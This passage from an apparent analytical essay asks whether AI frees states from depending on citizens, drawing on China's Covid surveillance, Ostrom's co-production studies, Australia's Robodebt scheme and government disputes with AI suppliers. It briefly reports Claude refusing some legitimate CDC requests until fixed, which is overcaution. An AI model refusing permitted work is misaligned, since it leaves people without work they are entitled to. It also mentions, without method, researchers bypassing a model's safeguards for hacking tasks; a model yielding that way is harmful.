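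In one case, though, the software did the work of many people. In June 2022 customers of several failing rural banks in Henan province planned to travel to the provincial capital to demand their savings. Officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red. Stopping them by older methods would have taken teams of police at stations all over the country. The move became a national scandal and the city punished five officials, but it is still the campaign's best example for the decoupling thesis.

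Compliance broke down that autumn. In October a protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the lockdowns and calling Xi Jinping a dictator. After a fire in the locked-down city of Urumqi killed ten people in late November, crowds gathered in many cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to delete. In Beijing, residents of several housing compounds argued with their neighbourhood committees over whether the committees had the legal right to shut them in, and some committees gave way and opened the gates. The health codes still worked, but residents were no longer willing to stay in, and local workers were no longer willing to make them.

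On 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions, partly because of the protests. The virus was also already spreading faster than the controls could contain it, and the campaign had exhausted local budgets and staff. But the state could not have continued without the people at the gate, whose authority had depended on their neighbours' willingness to obey.

Surveillance proved more useful once the crowds had gone home. The police traced some protesters through their phones and detained or questioned them, while censors removed discussion of the protests. The size of the crowd kept each marcher fairly safe in Leipzig in 1989, but a protester in Shanghai in 2022 might get a call from the police the next day. These calls take very few officers and make people think harder about joining the next protest.

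### Are there fewer watchers now?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that AI has greatly reduced the number of people who watch others in China. Sania and colleagues write that AI dramatically reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires, but they cite earlier work for this and don't count staff. Law, by contrast, reports that in censorship AI makes the first scan and people judge the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents on the censorship technology that China exports describe a similar arrangement, in which analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Law is a campaigner who wants to give dissidents hope, so he has reason to stress AI's limits, but the documents support his account.

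Law also says that nobody knows whether AI has made "stability maintenance", the official term for keeping public order, cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute put its 2019 cost at 1,332 billion yuan, 12 per cent more than the official military budget. There is no comparable recent figure that separates wages from equipment.

The government's plans suggest that it expects to need more neighbourhood staff. Its five-year plan for community services called for 18 community workers per 10,000 urban residents by 2025, while it was also promoting "smart" policing. These workers also look after the old and the poor, so the target is weak evidence of how much watching they do. But it does mean that the state still keeps local staff who know the residents and can visit them at home.

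Rulers have a political reason to prefer machines to informers. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged students from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely than informing by classmates to damage their trust in one another and in the regime.

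Saving money is a weaker reason to replace informers. According to Pei, most of them are unpaid, whereas facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning and networks need repairs and updates. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. A government trying to save would replace salaried patrol officers and censors first, which fits the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found. It would save little by dismissing unpaid informers, although a language model that reads group chats could take over their online work.

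## Can public services work without citizens taking part?

Chinese neighbourhood workers watch residents, but they also handle rubbish collection, fire safety and pensions. Watching does little for these services unless residents sort their rubbish, clear the stairwell and bring in the right papers. Nearly every public service needs some co-production, which is work by the people who use it. If AI can take over the state's part but not the users' part, even a state run largely by machines would depend on millions of ordinary people.

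In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large professional ones, and researchers at Indiana University compared similar neighbourhoods to see whether residents would gain. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist in the group who later won the Nobel prize in economics, recalls in *Crossing the Great Divide* (1996) that they found no case in which a large, centralised department gave better direct service. In trying to explain this, the researchers came to think that residents do part of the police's work. If nobody reports a break-in quickly, even a well-equipped department can do little about it.

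### Sewers in Brazil and schools in Nigeria

In the 1980s the share of Brazil's urban population with a water supply rose from 55 to 83 per cent, but the share with sewers rose only from 22 to 37 per cent, and most people with sewers lived in richer districts. Engineers laid large cast-iron pipes deep under the streets, to standards that poor districts could not afford. José Carlos de Melo, an engineer from Recife, proposed building only the main pipes this way and running small, shallow ones through people's yards or under the pavement. The smaller pipes cost about a quarter as much as conventional ones.

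Project staff then had to persuade each block to let the pipe through. They held a meeting on every block, which went ahead only if at least half the households came. Neighbours chose between a cheap route through their back yards and a more expensive one at the front, agreed how to maintain the pipes, and signed a petition that committed them to pay. The first blocks took four to six months to agree. Ostrom counts more than 75,000 connections in Brazil, serving 370,000 people. Some systems worked badly, especially where residents did their part but the public agency's contractors built poor main pipes.

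Residents gained some influence in return for their work. Planners could not limit the meetings to subjects they had chosen, and people who had negotiated over sewers went on to demand better service from other agencies. Evans (1996), in *Government Action, Social Capital and Development*, calls this "state-society synergy", meaning that an active government and an organised community make each other more effective. This fits the relational reading of infrastructural power, since the state could lay the pipes only with the agreement of the people whose yards they crossed.

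Ostrom's other case is primary education in Nigeria, where she did fieldwork in 1991. Villagers had built many of the country's mission schools, often housed and fed the teachers, and had some say over which teachers stayed. The military government took over the schools in the 1970s and launched universal primary education in 1976. Enrolment rose from 6.2 million in 1975 to 14.7 million in 1983. But the national government stopped paying for the schools in 1981, and for years afterwards different levels of government shifted the cost to one another. The approved textbooks changed every year, so pupils could not hand them down. By 1987 enrolment had fallen to 11.5 million.

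Ostrom's team visited four villages. All the schools were short of books, and local officials seldom visited them. In two villages parents supported the school anyway, and more than 80 per cent of pupils passed the leaving examination. In the other two, parents contributed little. At one of these schools, in Darhela, none of the 53 children enrolled in the first class had attended between January and July.

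The state gave all the villages similarly little, so the difference between them probably came from the families. Ostrom also argues that the government's takeover of the schools discouraged parents, but her evidence for this is weaker. Two of the villages kept up their support under the same policies, and she doesn't show how much parents in the other two had done before the takeover. Some families in those two villages also needed their children to work in the fields during the rainy season, regardless of who ran the school.

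### How much could the state do alone?

Ostrom belonged to the group of ten who wrote about the economics of co-production in Parks, Baker and colleagues (1980), *Consumers as Coproducers of Public Services*. They describe two ways in which the state's work and the citizens' work can combine. Let *R* be the state's input, *C* the citizens' input and *Q* the amount of service that results. If the inputs are substitutes, either can replace the other:

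*Q* = *aR* + *bC*,

where *a* and *b* are what an extra hour of each adds. Refuse collection is an example. Either the collector or the householder can carry the bin to the kerb. If the inputs are interdependent, they multiply:

*Q* = *A* · *R*ᵅ · *C*ᵝ,

where *A* sets the scale, and α and β are the percentages by which output rises when the state or the citizens do 1 per cent more. Teaching is their example, because a teacher's hour achieves more when the pupil is also working.

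To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that *a*, *b*, α and β are all 0.5, *A* is 1, and the state and the citizens each put in 100 hours. Both formulas then give an output of 100. The table shows how many hours the state needs to keep output at 100 when citizens put in fewer.

| Citizens' hours | State's hours, if substitutes | State's hours, if interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
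| 25 | 175 | 400 |
| 1 | 199 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 200 | no number is enough |

If AI cut the cost of the state's hours by three-quarters, the state could buy 400 hours for what 100 used to cost. Even in an interdependent service, that would make up for citizens who did only a quarter of their share. But the state could not make up for citizens who did nothing, however cheap AI made its hours, because the output of such a service depends on the state's contribution multiplied by the citizens' contribution.

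This protects citizens less than it seems, since hardly any service loses all of its users at once. As AI gets cheaper, the state can tolerate more of them dropping out, and it will plan for them to do less. Parks and colleagues explain that the cheapest mix of state and citizen work depends on what an hour costs on each side. If both cost the same, the cheapest way to produce 100 units in the interdependent example is 100 hours from each. If the state's hours cost a quarter as much, it is 200 hours from the state and 50 from citizens. If the two kinds of work are substitutes, whichever side is cheaper does everything.

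The interdependent formula also treats the two sides alike, which Parks and colleagues do not quite believe. They think pupils can learn a good deal without teachers, but teachers can teach little without the pupils' help. Adding a term for what citizens achieve by themselves would match this better:

*Q* = *A* · *R*ᵅ · *C*ᵝ + *bC*.

A determined pupil learns something even without a teacher, but no teacher, human or machine, can teach anything to a pupil who makes no effort.

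### Information, compliance and effort

Gordon Whitaker argued in *Coproduction* that citizens matter most in services meant to change people directly, such as education and health care, and less in those that change their surroundings. Services also differ in what they need from their users, and AI can supply some of these things more easily than others.

Issuing a benefit mostly requires information. The payment is the same whether a claimant writes her age on a form or an official looks it up, so AI can do most of the work if some register holds the facts. But often no register has them, and only the family may know whether a couple still live together or whether a daughter gets up at night to look after her father.

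Police can do some of their work without citizens' help, but not all of it. Cameras can replace some witnesses, but they record very little domestic violence, so the police need victims to come forward and often to testify. The Gestapo likewise needed people to report what was said at home. Householders also do much of the prevention. Parks and colleagues think people can protect their own homes to some extent without the police, and that household precautions do more than fire brigades to limit losses from fire.

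Vaccination depends on compliance more strictly than the interdependent formula implies. If a clinic can give 100 injections and 25 children come, it gives 25, and hiring more nurses makes no difference. But compliance is easy to check, so a government can compel it, for example by keeping unvaccinated children out of school. Even strong governments sometimes hesitate to compel vaccination. In late November 2022 China could still shut people in their homes, yet only about 40 per cent of its over-80s had received a Covid booster.

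Teaching depends on pupils' effort, which is much harder to check. Parks and colleagues point out that a firm can dismiss a worker who shirks, whereas a town cannot easily replace its residents. A town could fine people who don't do their share, but watching them all would cost too much. AI might make such monitoring affordable. In 2018 a high school in Hangzhou scanned its pupils' faces every 30 seconds to check whether they were paying attention. A state that used AI in this way would depend on people's effort as much as before but would get more of it by force. It would not get all the effort it wanted, because bored pupils soon learn to fake attention.

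Managing a chronic illness takes both effort and information. A woman with diabetes who spends three hours a year with doctors and nurses looks after herself for the other 8,757. She tests her blood, watches what she eats and works out her insulin. Some insulin pumps now do part of this work by reading a glucose sensor and adjusting the dose. A patient who uses one still has to wear and refill it, and usually has to enter her meals.

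The pump example is a reason not to treat the formulas as fixed. Ostrom stresses that inventive people can change how the inputs combine. De Melo did this when he separated the main pipes from the small ones so that residents could do more of the work. Engineers can also redesign the work so that users do less, and AI gives them many more chances to do so.

Users do not always gain much power over the state when public services depend on their effort. If tax inspectors stop work, the government loses money, but a pupil who stops work mostly harms herself. A patient with diabetes cannot usefully threaten to neglect her condition to get a better clinic. Refusal has more force when the consequences fall on someone else, as when witnesses to a gang murder won't talk to detectives, or when the parents of a whole school keep their children at home. It also works best when many people refuse together.

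### Acting and being recorded

Early writing on digital government mostly expected technology to increase co-production, because residents could report a broken street light from their phones. Some scholars had become more doubtful by the late 2010s. The conference slides *Opportunity or threat* (2019) list four possible effects described by Veiko Lember, a public administration researcher:

- technology can help only indirectly, as electronic signatures do;
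- it can add a new kind of co-production, such as crowdfunding for a public project;
- it can replace co-production, as remote monitoring and predictive algorithms may;
- it can let citizens run a service among themselves, with no public body involved.

There was little systematic evidence about which of these possibilities was the most common. Older technologies give the doubters some support. Cars and radios let the police answer calls faster, but officers who had patrolled on foot now met fewer residents.

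AI makes it easier to replace citizens' participation because it can extract useful information from records that people never meant as reports. For example, a city could find its potholes in three ways. Residents can phone the council. Volunteers can install an app like Street Bump, which was used in Boston around 2012 and detected jolts through the phone's motion sensor while they drove. The city could also buy similar data from a car manufacturer, without most drivers knowing. The caller decides to help each time, while the volunteer decides once and can delete the app. The driver whose car sends the data never decided to help, so she is not cooperating, although the city learns as much from her as from the others.

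The caller can also raise something the city did not ask about. She can complain that her street is always mended last, and find out at a residents' meeting that the next street has the same complaint. The Brazilian planners needed residents to attend their meetings, so they had to deal with the subjects residents raised. A city that gets its information from cars has no such meeting and may never hear which repairs people would put first. Its roads might still be better than before, so residents could lose a means of influence without noticing any decline in the service.

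Taking data cannot fully replace citizens' cooperation, because it gives the state information but not compliance or effort. A hospital that predicts from a patient's phone that he has stopped taking his pills still has to persuade him to start again. Taking data for one purpose may also discourage people from cooperating with another. Immigrants in the United States who learn that Medicaid, a health insurance programme, passed addresses to immigration officers have a good reason not to enrol, and perhaps not to see a doctor. The state would then find it harder to vaccinate their children, even though it knew more about where they lived.

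### Benefits without an application

A state can serve its citizens better by not requiring paperwork from them, as Austria does with family allowance. Since May 2015, parents of a baby born there have usually not needed to apply. The registry office records the birth and passes the details to the tax authorities, who check whether the family qualifies and start paying. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, they write to the parents. This spares most parents a form in the weeks after the birth, and families that have never heard of the allowance still get it.

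The United States did something similar on a much larger scale in 2020. About ten weeks after Congress approved the first pandemic payments, the tax agency had sent out 159 million of them, most to people who had done nothing to claim. It worked from recent tax returns and benefit records. In its haste, it also sent nearly 1.1 million payments to people who had died. In September the agency wrote to about nine million people, mostly with very low incomes, who had not filed a return and might have missed the money. The people who most needed the payment were therefore the most likely to have to claim it.

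Both schemes used information that people or their employers had already given for another reason. American taxpayers, for example, had supplied it when they filed their returns. Automatic payment spared people a second round of form-filling, but the state still needed the first. Citizens also lost very little influence, since people do not put pressure on governments by refusing to claim child allowances.

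Another advantage of automatic payment is that if the office makes a mistake or the parents ignore its letters, the usual result is a late or mistaken payment. An office that recovers money automatically uses much the same records, but the people it writes to bear the cost of its mistakes.

### Robodebt

Australia ran an automated scheme to recover welfare debts, publicly known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. *The Chancellor Trap* uses it as its example. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and was much cruder than AI, but it took officials out of the decision, as AI-run administration would.

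Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared these reports with the annual income that employers gave the tax office. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the record, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact figures.

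Robodebt dropped most of these steps. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview. The software sent the recipient a message about the gap, with an instruction to explain it online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, it spread her income evenly over the period her employer had stated, which was often the whole year. Where her averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department demanded repayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

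Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work, then stops and claims benefits for the other sixteen, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$200 in each of the sixteen fortnights, or A$3,200 in all, although she owed nothing. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

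The department thus cut its own work and increased the recipients'. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled others to produce the records. It therefore asked the weaker party to do what it could have done more easily itself. It also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In terms of the production functions, the department counted the cost of its own hours but not of the recipients'.

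In September 2016 the department expanded Robodebt from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had got in touch. Some of the others had moved house, and some had not used the department's online account for years. The software needed a reply to get the answer right, but at that response rate it was going to produce many debts without one. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

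The department needed recipients' payslips or their employers' records to calculate a correct debt, because no amount of computing could recover fortnightly earnings from a yearly total. But it needed very little from recipients to collect money, since it could deduct the debt from a current benefit or take it out of a tax refund. A government that cares only about the amount collected can treat silence as agreement and run the service without recipients' cooperation, even if the service seemed to depend on it.

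The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had warned it that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials gave him a misleading account of that legal advice. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income.

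The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because key admissions they made could not be used in a criminal trial.

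These findings complicate the explanation in *The Chancellor Trap* that automation hid the harm from ministers. Newspapers were full of stories about wrong debts by January 2017, and the country's main welfare charity body had written to the minister the month before. Ministers defended the scheme in public for nearly three more years. They had been warned, but a new debt no longer required an officer to look at the file and believe that the money was owed. Senior officials were still in place, and they mostly helped to keep the scheme going. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission nonetheless thought that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

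The scheme did not save much official labour either. Automation had removed the officers who checked debts, but the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries from people who had received them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that the government publish its business rules and algorithms for independent experts to check, and consider giving a body the power to audit them. These measures would help people who already suspect an error more than the many who never answered the first letter. A more useful rule for those who never answered would be that not replying can never count as proof of a debt, which would force the department to get its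 evidence from employers.

Recipients stopped Robodebt by going to court. Two of them challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped raising debts this way, and on the same day other recipients began a class action. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The joint lawsuit gave recipients influence over the scheme that they had lacked when the government sent them hundreds of thousands of separate letters.

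Recipients won more compensation after the royal commission published its evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, about a third of the number who received refunds, though the two groups may differ. The government could raise debts against people who never replied, but recipients had to register by 15 May to receive this compensation.

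## Does a state run on AI depend on the companies that supply it?

Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic that a welfare department could program itself, but very few governments could build a leading AI model. A state that replaced its clerks and informers with AI would need companies to supply the models, the computers and some of the data. Those companies belong to what Mann calls civil society, and they could refuse. Critics of the decoupling thesis can therefore reply that AI only changes whom a state depends on.

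### What suppliers could withhold

A few companies supply most of the chips and computing capacity for AI. Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

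A supplier's power over the state depends on how soon the state would suffer from losing it and how long the state would need to find a substitute. The times below are rough estimates.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When the state would suffer | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model on its own servers | Access to the model | Within hours | Days for a chatbot, months for a system at the centre of an agency's work |
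| Developer that has given the state a copy | Newer models | After months, as the copy falls behind | Months |
| Cloud firms | Computing power and stored files | Within hours | Months |
| Chip firms | New chips | After a year or more, since old chips keep working | Many years, if the state had to make its own |
| Engineers | Their work | Within weeks | Weeks or months, through another contractor |
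| Data suppliers | New records | After months, as old records go out of date | Days, if another firm sells the same data |

The estimates for models come partly from events in the United States. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Treasury removed Claude within about a week, but the Defense Department gave itself 180 days to do so.

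Cloud customers can protect themselves against losing a provider if they have some warning. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Protests by a supplier's engineers don't necessarily stop a project either. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work.

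Governments can often pass a law that makes companies hand over data, as they do with banks and employers. They have much less power over the supply of chips, because a new chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip companies are therefore the hardest suppliers to replace, but a cutoff by them would also take the longest to do any harm, because the chips already in a government's data centre would keep working.

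### Magnates without castles

In Mann's account, a feudal king also governed through infrastructure that other people controlled and provided by contract. His leading nobles attached conditions to their help. In 1214 a group of English barons refused to fight for King John in France or to pay for others to go, and the next year rebel barons forced him to accept Magna Carta. An AI company sets the same kind of condition when its usage policy lists things customers must not do with its models.

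But a baron who quarrelled with the king had a castle and armed men, whereas AI companies have no soldiers and their data centres stand on territory that some state controls. According to Public Seminar's review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* (2026), they also need a government's help to expand, because they can get enough land, water, minerals and energy only if it removes regulations, gives tax breaks and overrides local opposition.

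A modern government can drop one supplier and buy from a competitor, whereas a king could seldom get rid of an earl without a fight. And unlike a knight, who went home when his term of service ended, a copy of a model the government has bought stays on its servers.

Modern states are also much better than medieval ones at compelling people. King John had legal claims on his barons but needed other barons to enforce them. The American government can require a company to fill government orders first, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, or forbid it to serve foreigners, and it has the staff to make the company comply. Companies have to rely on the courts for the protection that barons got from their castles. Courts can rule against the government, but they are slow, and a ruling protects a company only if the government obeys it.

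A supplier might be stronger than a magnate in one respect, because an earl could keep the king out of one region, while one cloud company might serve every ministry. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, describe "installation followed by lock-in", in which a government adopts a company's system and only later finds out how hard it is to contest or leave. They cite Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, which began at £330 million and may reach £500 million. They are openly hostile to Palantir's founders, and the higher figure doesn't prove lock-in, since the health service may be buying more. Still, hospitals that have organised their work around one system would pay a lot to avoid changing it.

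### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how far a supplier's conditions can restrain a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

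Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were contract terms, separate from the refusals Anthropic trains into its models. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

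On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

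After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Congress wrote the law on supply chain risks with sabotage by adversaries in mind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the Pentagon had never publicly labeled a company a supply chain risk under that law, and that private customers also began to move away from Anthropic.

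While some officials were punishing Anthropic, others still needed its models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April Anthropic showed officials Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

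Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. O'Keefe thinks the whole dispute has intensified the debate about how the law should limit the government's use of AI.

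The courts' final rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation before her. Her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

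The judges disagreed about what the Pentagon had to fear. The majority in Washington accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly, causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model does not fully answer this worry, because a model could also refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models, which are equally hard to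 predict, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

The political case for the government is stronger than the technical one. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company can't expect to be part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars. The institute, which supports Trump's policies, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its argument justifies buying from another company, which Amodei had offered to help with, but not forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

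On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but not of other government work. The administration is divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

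Anthropic's refusal made two uses of AI a public issue, and the company won a ruling that may protect other companies. But the refusal never left the Pentagon short of AI.

### China, and countries that buy abroad

China's party-state has more control over its technology companies. From late 2020 it fined them for anti-competitive conduct, refused mergers and blocked the $34 billion stock market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. According to Public Seminar, Srnicek thinks this brought the companies into line with the state's goals. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese developer that opposed mass surveillance would probably not say so in public, and it would have no independent court to appeal to.

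But the Party cannot discipline Nvidia or TSMC. Srnicek argues that China emphasizes spreading AI through its industries over building the most advanced models largely because it is short of computing power and advanced chips. China therefore needs little voluntary cooperation from its own companies, but it has to worry about foreign ones and the governments that control what they may sell.

In June 2026, countries that buy AI models abroad saw how little control they have over access to them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict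 access to an AI model.

The government acted after researchers, reportedly at Amazon, bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that the flaws they found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so Anthropic's own supplier may have helped prompt the government's action. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, nonetheless found the export order easier to defend legally than the supply chain designation.

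Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after a nineteen-day shutdown. In return, it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

Foreign governments also lost access, including close allies, many of which already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. They had no dispute with Anthropic and could not have kept the service by conceding to it. A government that buys AI abroad therefore depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Its own citizens gain nothing from this, because a foreign government that switches off the tax office's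 software does so for its own reasons, whereas the country's tax officials may refuse an unjust order for the taxpayers' sake.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Governments can reduce their dependence on developers by using open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its training produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the developer's consent. The developer cannot withdraw the copy, change it or see what people do with it.

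Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can hardly enforce a licence that forbids certain uses. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Users can also remove many of a model's built-in refusals by training it further. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon would not have needed a contract with the company to use the model.

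The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. This gap matters little for most government work, since a model that can check a tax return today can still check one next year. It matters more against an opponent who may have a better model, such as when an army defends its networks. Developers of closed models therefore have more hold over armies and intelligence agencies than over the offices that deal with ordinary citizens.

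Open weights also offer foreign buyers some protection, because Washington could not recall copies they had already downloaded. But a government that runs its own copy still needs chips, a data centre and engineers, and it cannot make the developer publish the next version.

### A few firms or a whole population

Even if AI left a state as dependent as before, the dependence might restrain it less. Suppose a government would lose half its tax revenue if 50,000 inspectors refused to work, and after automation would lose the same amount if three companies refused. To end the inspectors' refusal, it would have to satisfy or frighten tens of thousands of people, some of whom would hold out whatever it did, whereas with the companies it would only have to persuade three boards of directors, whose members are publicly known.

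Anthropic's losses suggest how unequal a dispute between a state and its AI supplier can be. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but it says the blacklisting has cost it billions. If the true figure is $2 billion, the government could threaten the company with a loss ten times the contract's maximum value, and other suppliers can make the same comparison. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic now argues the Washington ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

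Companies do not always give way to the state, and Anthropic held out even while preparing to sell shares to the public. Three companies can coordinate more easily than 50,000 inspectors, and Mann thought democracies were feeble against dominant groups. If OpenAI and the other developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, seize a model, or make do with an open one. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI signed with the Pentagon.

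Suppliers with leverage are likely to use it mainly for themselves. Few companies are harder to replace than Nvidia, which has argued for freer trade. The Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China, then allowed sales of a more advanced one. Srnicek attributes these decisions to competition among technology companies for the government's favour. If he is right, a state can depend heavily on its suppliers and make them large concessions without conceding anything to the public. When states needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, citizens used that leverage to win the vote and legal rights. Companies have much less reason to ask for these on the public's behalf.

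O'Keefe proposes that Congress forbid the use of AI in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence until it has approved the particular system. Companies that wilfully helped with an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties. This would make it harder for the government to get round one company's refusal by going to a competitor, because the competitor would be breaking the law too. But federal prosecutors work for the executive, so a company that helped a president break the rule might face no penalty until he left office.

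## Does AI also give society more power over the state?

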